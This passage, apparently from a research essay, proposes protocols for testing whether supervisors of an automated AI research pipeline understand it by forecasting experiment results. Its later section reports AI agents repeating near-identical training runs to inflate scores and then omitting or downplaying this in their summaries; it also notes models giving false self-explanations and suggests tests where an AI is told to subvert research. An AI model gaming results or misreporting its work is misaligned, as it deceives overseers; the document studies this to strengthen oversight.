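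If the model passed many tests of this kind, it would have the ability that de Regt calls understanding, at least for small training runs. Someone who thinks understanding also requires conscious insight would not be convinced, but no forecasting score could settle that disagreement. For both the model's forecasts and a supervisor's, the practical question is whether they will stay accurate when conditions change.

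### Understanding a noisy system

People can also understand an experiment well and still predict its result badly. Suppose method A is better than method B by half a percentage point on average, but the score of a single run varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. If a team trains one model with each method, A will score higher only 64% of the time. Even a researcher who knows exactly how much better A is can't expect to be right more often than that. With five seeds for each method, A has the higher average 79% of the time, and the team would need about 22 seeds for each method to reach 95%.

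Altmejd and colleagues make the same point about replications. If an effect is real and the new experiment has a 90% chance of detecting it, someone who knows the effect is real will still be wrong one time in ten. They estimate that even an ideal forecaster would probably be right less than 90% of the time. If 90% is the highest achievable score, a score of 69% is nearly half of the way from guessing (50%) to that limit, compared with 38% of the way to a perfect score. Dividing a score this way, as the lens model also does, keeps the tester from blaming a person for noise.

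Understanding is hardest to detect from forecasts of rare events. A researcher might know that a certain setting makes one run in 20 collapse, when several unusual examples happen to arrive together. Asked whether the next run will collapse, the researcher should say "no", as will a colleague who has never heard of the problem, and both will be right 95% of the time. Asking for probabilities barely helps. If the researcher always says 5% and the colleague always says 0%, their long-run Brier scores will be 0.0475 and 0.05. Yet only the researcher can explain a collapse when it happens. According to the theory of the philosopher Wesley Salmon, which the encyclopedia also describes, the researcher understands the collapse just as well as the 19 normal runs, because the same facts and probabilities account for both.

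A better question concerns a less noisy outcome that depends on the same knowledge. The tester could ask how many of the next 200 runs will collapse if the team removes the unusual examples. The informed researcher will predict almost none, while the colleague has no reason to expect any change.

### How much a score should count

A forecasting score is evidence of understanding only to the extent that people without understanding would score differently. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability that someone who understands would get the observed score by the probability that someone who doesn't would get it. A ratio of 1 means the score is no evidence either way.

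Suppose that on ordinary experiments, people who understand the setup predict correctly 75% of the time and people who only follow the usual trend do so 70% of the time. A researcher gets 37 out of 50 right. Each right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.75 ÷ 0.70, and each wrong one by 0.25 ÷ 0.30, so the result is

(0.75 ÷ 0.70)^37 × (0.25 ÷ 0.30)^13 ≈ 12.8 × 0.093 ≈ 1.2.

The researcher's 74% looks good, but a person who only follows the trend would get the same score almost as often.

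Now suppose the tester asks about experiments on which the usual trend fails. People who understand the setup are right 70% of the time, because these questions are a little harder, while people who follow the trend are right only 30% of the time. The researcher gets 7 out of 10 right, which gives

(0.70 ÷ 0.30)^7 × (0.30 ÷ 0.70)^3 = (7 ÷ 3)^4 ≈ 30.

The researcher's percentage is lower than before, and the test is a fifth as long, but the evidence is about 25 times as strong. The tester's conclusion should also depend on how common understanding was to begin with.

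| | 37 out of 50 on ordinary questions | 7 out of 10 where the trend fails |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 30 |
| Probability of understanding, if half of the staff understand | 55% | 97% |
| Probability of understanding, if one in ten understands | 12% | 77% |

More ordinary questions could make up the difference, but reaching a ratio of 30 would take about 550 of them, with 75% answered correctly, and few researchers would answer that many.

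These figures are invented, and in practice the percentages for the two groups are hard to estimate. The tester can estimate the lower one from the results of simple methods, such as nearest neighbors or extending a curve, and of people who are new to the setup but have the same records. For the higher one, the tester could use the people who built the setup, although some of them may understand it less well than assumed. Uncertainty in these percentages makes the ratio uncertain too. Dividing people into those who understand and those who don't is also a simplification, since most researchers understand some parts of a setup and not others. A separate ratio for each topic would be more realistic but require more questions.

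### Choosing questions where the usual trend fails

A question doesn't help here if both groups will probably answer it correctly, or if noise will leave both doing little better than chance. The tester should look for experiments where a simple method predicts one result, knowledge of the setup suggests another, and the expected difference is much larger than the variation between seeds. The Muon variant meets all three conditions.

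The tester can find such questions by running the simple method on every planned experiment and asking someone who knows the setup which of the method's forecasts will be wrong. Good candidates include changes that duplicate something already in the setup and improvements that depend on a condition the new run no longer meets.

Testers should choose the questions before the results arrive. If they wait and pick experiments that went against the trend, some of those results will be due to chance, and people who understood the experiments will have predicted them wrongly. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases in which a model made a mistake, which requires choosing cases after seeing the model's answers. This is safer with a model that always gives the same answer to the same text.

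If a test contains only exceptions, people who notice that the usual trend always fails can score 100% by predicting the opposite, without understanding anything. Pairing questions solves this problem, as with the two airliners whose clearances differed. In one question, the team adds the Muon variant to a setup that already uses Muon, and in the other, to a similar setup that doesn't. Someone who always follows the trend gets one of the two right, and so does someone who always predicts the opposite. If the tester gives credit only for getting both right, both people score zero, and someone who guesses by coin toss scores 25% on average. Someone who gets 90% of the ordinary questions and 70% of the exceptions right would get about 63% of the pairs right, if the two kinds of mistake are independent.

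### What stated reasons add

A written reason can show that a correct prediction was a lucky guess, or that a wrong one came from sound knowledge. For example, someone who predicts a loss from the Muon variant because "Nanochat already uses Muon" has given better evidence of understanding than someone who writes "most changes don't work". Hong and Roth asked participants for a short reason with every prediction, and their analysis of these reasons suggests that the model's explanations helped people predict its answers.

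The same rule applies to reasons as to scores. Suppose 60% of people who understand the setup would mention that it already uses Muon, compared with 10% of people who don't understand it, so that mentioning this has a likelihood ratio of 6. On a question where the trend fails, a correct answer has a ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.3, and a wrong answer has a ratio of about 0.43. If the reason is equally common among right and wrong answers within each group, the ratios can be multiplied. The right reason then gives a total of about 14 with a correct answer and about 2.6 with a wrong one, so a researcher who knew what mattered but was unlucky still gets some credit.

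If everyone in a laboratory has heard that gains from Muon aren't additive, people who don't understand why will repeat it, and the ratio will fall toward 1. Reasons can also be specific and wrong. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined language models' explanations of their own behavior, including explanations from models trained to give better ones. The trained models' confident claims about what would change their behavior were often false. Their explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate.

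The best way to check a researcher's reason for a forecast is to derive another prediction from it. Douglas argues in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009) that an explanation's strength lies in its ability to generate new, testable predictions. "Nanochat already uses Muon" implies that the variant should do better in a version of Nanochat without Muon, while "Most changes don't work" implies no such difference. The tester can ask both researchers to predict the result of that second experiment, record their answers, and then run the experiment. If the variant does just as badly without Muon, the first researcher's reason was wrong, even though it led to a correct forecast.

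## Testing the people who supervise an automated research pipeline

No one appears to have published a test in which the supervisors of an automated research pipeline regularly forecast its experiments. In the closest precedent, a study by Shenoy and colleagues, researchers forecast six new experiments about as well as ten leading AI models did. However, they made forecasts only once, and a person was in charge of the work. In *rTaste* (2026), six AI models forecast the results of experiments they had proposed, and no people took part.

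In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen measures of how automation is changing AI research and its oversight, but none requires staff to predict a result. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that they know of no published scheme that lets leading developers continue only if the people responsible show that they understand what they are building. The protocol below is therefore a proposal, although other studies have tried most of its parts separately.

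### From random draw to score

A tester from outside the research team runs the protocol. Each week, the tester picks eight experiments at random for each supervisor from those the agents are about to run, so that nobody can choose experiments that make the supervisors look good or bad. The tester can also add some matched pairs in which the usual trend should fail in one of the two experiments, because these are better evidence of understanding. The tester should report results from these pairs separately.

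Suppose one of the eight experiments doubles the share of mathematics in the training text. The current recipe scores 58.0% on a benchmark, and similar changes have raised it by a median of half a point, so the reference forecast is 58.5%. The tester shows the supervisor this figure, a description of the experiment, the code change and the records of earlier runs. The supervisor gives the probability that the score will be above 58.5%, a best guess at the score and a reason. Because the threshold is the reference forecast, someone who knows only the usual trend will be right about half the time. The tester has to keep the threshold up to date, or supervisors will notice that most results fall on one side of it.

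The reason needs a form, because people and models leave things out. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, used a card with six fields:

- the direction of the effect
- its size
- something measurable that should change along the way
- the conditions under which the change should help
- a result that would prove the reasoning wrong
- what would happen if something were different

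An AI model covered all six in 59 of 60 proposals when it had to fill in the card, and in none of 60 when it wrote them in the ordinary way. The cards didn't measurably improve a model's forecasts. In one set of experiments, they brought repeated forecasts of the same result 64.5% closer together but barely changed the average error, so consistent forecasts aren't necessarily accurate. The card is still useful because the tester can check its claims later, for example whether the loss on mathematics text fell early in the run.

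The tester locks the answers in a time-stamped file that neither the supervisors nor the agents can open. An AI forecaster answers the same questions as the supervisors, using the same material. The tester should record the forecaster's version and settings, since the best model Bansal and colleagues tested explained 35% of the variation in results at its lowest reasoning effort and 49% at its highest.

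The experiment then runs with three seeds and averages 59.6%. The supervisor had given a 75% chance that the result would beat 58.5%, and a best guess of 60.0%, which is off by 0.4 points. The AI forecaster's guess of 59.0% is off by 0.6 points, and the reference forecast is off by 1.1. The supervisor's Brier score is 0.06, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%. After several months, the tester calculates each supervisor's skill score against the reference forecast and compares it with the AI forecaster's.

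### Six months of forecasts

As with the pairs of research ideas, distinguishing a supervisor who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses takes about 190 questions. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, the calculation is

n = ((1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.49) ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 194.

Here 0.50 and 0.49 are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer from the guesser and the supervisor, and 0.10 is the difference in accuracy. 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 the chance of detection.

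The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues spent 9.1 minutes on each pair of ideas. At that speed, 190 forecasts would take about 29 hours and cost about $3,400, using the $119 hourly rate that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts. A supervisor making eight forecasts a week would spend 73 minutes on them, plus the time to write reasons, and would finish the test in 24 weeks. That is manageable, but the pipeline could change a great deal in that time, and the score would average over the whole period.

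Asking for a number as well as a direction reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose the predicted and actual differences from the reference forecast both follow normal curves centered on zero. Someone who gets the direction right 60% of the time then has a correlation of about 0.31 between predicted and actual differences, which takes only about 80 questions, or 12 hours, to detect. Real results include crashes and other extreme values, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

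Detecting a decline in a supervisor's accuracy is harder than detecting skill. With 192 questions in each half-year, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 14 percentage points, such as from 70% to 56%. Five supervisors forecasting different experiments would produce 960 answers per half-year, enough to detect a fall of about 6 points in the team's accuracy. If all five forecast the same experiments, their answers would be much less informative, as when 88 experts all answered one question about METR's trial.

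### Experiments that never run

Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run the experiment. Developers have good reason to build pipelines that use predictions this way. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a language model forecast the final results of pretraining runs that had used 20% of their computing budget. Continuing only the run it forecast to do best in each group gave a final loss close to the best available, and took at least a third less computing than continuing the runs that were leading at that point. The forecasts brought no such gain in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Each decision to stop a run also changes which runs are left for anyone to forecast.

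If the pipeline learns to skip experiments whose results are easy to predict, the supervisors' scores could fall even if they understand as much as before. Suppose agents propose 1,000 experiments, and supervisors correctly predict the results of 90% of the 600 easy ones and 60% of the 400 hard ones. If all of them run, the supervisors score 78%. If the pipeline skips 480 of the easy ones, the same supervisors score 67% on the 520 that remain.

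The tester can fix this by drawing the questions before the pipeline discards any experiments, then running every experiment drawn. *rTaste* comes close, since a separate agent attempted every proposed experiment, however the models had ranked it. A large pipeline could instead run one in ten of the experiments it would have skipped and count each one ten times. In the example, 48 extra runs would bring the expected score back to 78%. The tester should also prevent the pipeline from stopping the chosen runs early or, where full runs would take too many resources, ask about the score at the point where the pipeline decides whether to stop.

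None of this works unless the agents log the proposals they drop. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, similarly argues that scientists in general should keep a short record, as they work, of which choices AI shaped.

Experiments can also become harder to predict for other reasons, so the tester needs a measure of difficulty. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* reports that AI forecasts had wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict. If this also holds for machine-learning experiments, the tester can group questions by the width of the AI forecaster's range and compare supervisors' scores within each group. The tester should use the same version of the forecaster throughout, although it will gradually become outdated as the pipeline adopts methods absent from its training data. Running the newest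 model alongside it would help show when that happens.

### Forecasts borrowed from an AI

A supervisor who asks a chatbot for the answer could score well without understanding the experiment. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) tested whether a GPT-4 chatbot improved people's forecasts. In 2023, they asked 223 people from a university's volunteer pool to forecast 24 effects from an unpublished experiment on how people react to anger at work. The participants then revised their forecasts using either the chatbot or an internet search. The median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot and from 0.30 to 0.28 with the search. Only the improvement with the chatbot was statistically significant, but it wasn't significantly larger than the improvement with the search.

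GPT-4 had a median squared error of 0.09 on its own, so most participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its forecasts. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) found larger gains from advice. Among 991 people answering six forecasting questions, those with a strong AI assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker one. These gains appeared even when the researchers had designed the strong assistant to be overconfident and to ignore base rates.

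Both studies are old for this field, and no newer trial appears to have measured how much current models help people forecast machine-learning experiments. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for AI influence on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, by comparing forecasts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The analysis found no clear influence, but it could not have detected a small one. The later forecasts also date from early 2023, when fewer people used such tools.

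Spiro also found that the errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, which suggests that a tester could spot copied forecasts by their shared errors. But a high correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because Spiro defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two people chose probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25, for events that happen half the time, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8.

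Controlling when the AI is available is simpler. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) points out that nobody can see whether a researcher formed a view before asking an AI, so it is better to test whether they can answer for the work without one. The supervisor could make a first forecast in a monitored room, with the records but no AI, and a second at their own desk with their usual tools. Lippert and colleagues used the same order. The first forecast tests what the supervisor knows, and the second tests how well the supervisor and the tools predict together.

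The unaided test shows how much supervisors could check if the AI were wrong. Some supervisors will object that they never work without AI, and the test is artificial for them. Bodkin and colleagues quote one such person, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code anymore.

### Rewards for safe experiments

If a laboratory pays supervisors for accurate forecasts, they have a reason to approve experiments with predictable results, such as a tenth small adjustment to the learning rate, over untried designs. Drawing test questions at random doesn't prevent this, because supervisors influence which experiments the tester can draw from.

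Scoring supervisors against the reference forecast removes much of the temptation to run routine experiments. The reference is also nearly right on these experiments, so a supervisor gains little by forecasting them accurately. The laboratory should also pay supervisors a flat fee for taking part and show managers only the team's results. The tester can check whether the share of routine experiments rises once testing begins.

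Supervisors can also make their own forecasts come true, for example by cutting short a run they expected to fail. But they must remain free to stop a run that is going wrong, even if doing so affects their score. When they intervene, the tester can score the forecast against an untouched copy of the run, as with simulated traffic, provided this is safe and the resources allow it. Otherwise the tester should void the question and report the number of voided questions.

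### Results taken from the agents' reports

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes why a tester can't use an agent's summary of its own work as the answer key. Their organization, the research group Epoch AI, gave two models 3,000 hours of computing each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and neither came close. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that a method would look good by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. In its summary, Claude Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them.

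If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. Suppose a supervisor correctly predicts that a useless method will bring no gain, and the agent reports the best of ten runs. A tester who relied on the report would mark the supervisor wrong. If agents did this more often, supervisors' test scores would fall even though their predictions were correct.

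The answer key should therefore come from the logs of the system that starts the runs, and the agents must not be able to edit those logs. The sealed question should say how many seeds count and that the answer is the average of their results. In the project described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. The tester needs not only such a ledger but also a list of every run, including those nobody reported.

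The tester should then rerun a random sample of the experiments with new seeds, which also helps estimate the noise floor. The question should also fix the computing time. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for the slower training of GPT-5.6 Sol's method and excluded gains from reruns.

### Where the pipeline is heading

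A supervisor might predict most single experiments correctly and still not notice that the agents have spent three months improving one benchmark at the expense of everything else, so the test also needs to include questions about the whole pipeline. For example, the tester could ask what share of computing will go to mathematics by the end of March, which of three methods the next large run will use, or when the main benchmark score will pass 80%.

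*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* asked people similar questions about 100 advances in AI research: whether each would happen, by which approach, and when. People did better than GPT-4o on all three kinds of question when given the same evidence, scoring 0.65 on dates compared with the model's 0.54. GPT-4o is an old model, so this doesn't show that people would still beat an AI forecaster.

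Such questions take months to resolve. At eight per quarter, a supervisor would need about six years to answer 190 of them. The tester should therefore discuss each wrong answer with the supervisor instead of relying on an average. A supervisor who expected 20% of the computing to go to mathematics when the actual share was 60% has missed something important, regardless of their other scores.

### Acting on a falling score

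When supervisors' scores fall, the tester should compare them with the other forecasts before drawing a conclusion.

| Pattern over several months | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors and the unchanged AI forecaster both get worse | Harder, noisier or less familiar experiments | Repeated runs and the sample of skipped experiments |
| Supervisors get worse without AI but not with it | They rely on AI for things they used to know | Whether they can explain recent results unaided |
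| Supervisors get worse with and without AI, while the AI forecaster doesn't | They have lost track of the pipeline or are rushing | Time spent per forecast, then questions about the work itself |

The last pattern, if it persists, could justify giving supervisors fewer agents to oversee and having them run some experiments themselves. It could also justify slowing the agents' work in the areas supervisors predict worst until someone finds the cause. It couldn't justify concluding that the agents' results are wrong, because researchers often mispredict sound experiments. A modest fall in one supervisor's score also wouldn't be a fair reason to remove them, because a single person's score varies so much by chance.

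A steady score wouldn't justify dropping other checks, either. Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which covers what forecasts miss. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, and the people responsible explain it without AI, much as a student defends a thesis. As a group, they need to understand its design and what the code does thoroughly, and know its findings well. If they fail, they must stop developing the work until they have fixed the problem.

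The audit doesn't require staff to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field already knows. Forecasts can at least test whether staff can predict that behavior. They are also harder to prepare for, since staff can study finished work before an audit. But an audit can reveal that nobody understands a piece of code, even when that code doesn't affect the benchmark score.

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Forecasts test only understanding. To test control, they suggest instructing an AI system to subvert research in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's safeguards catch it. They also suggest tracking how much AI-generated work turns out to have defects at each level of human review. If defects rise while forecasts stay accurate, the supervisors can foresee results but aren't catching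 enough mistakes.
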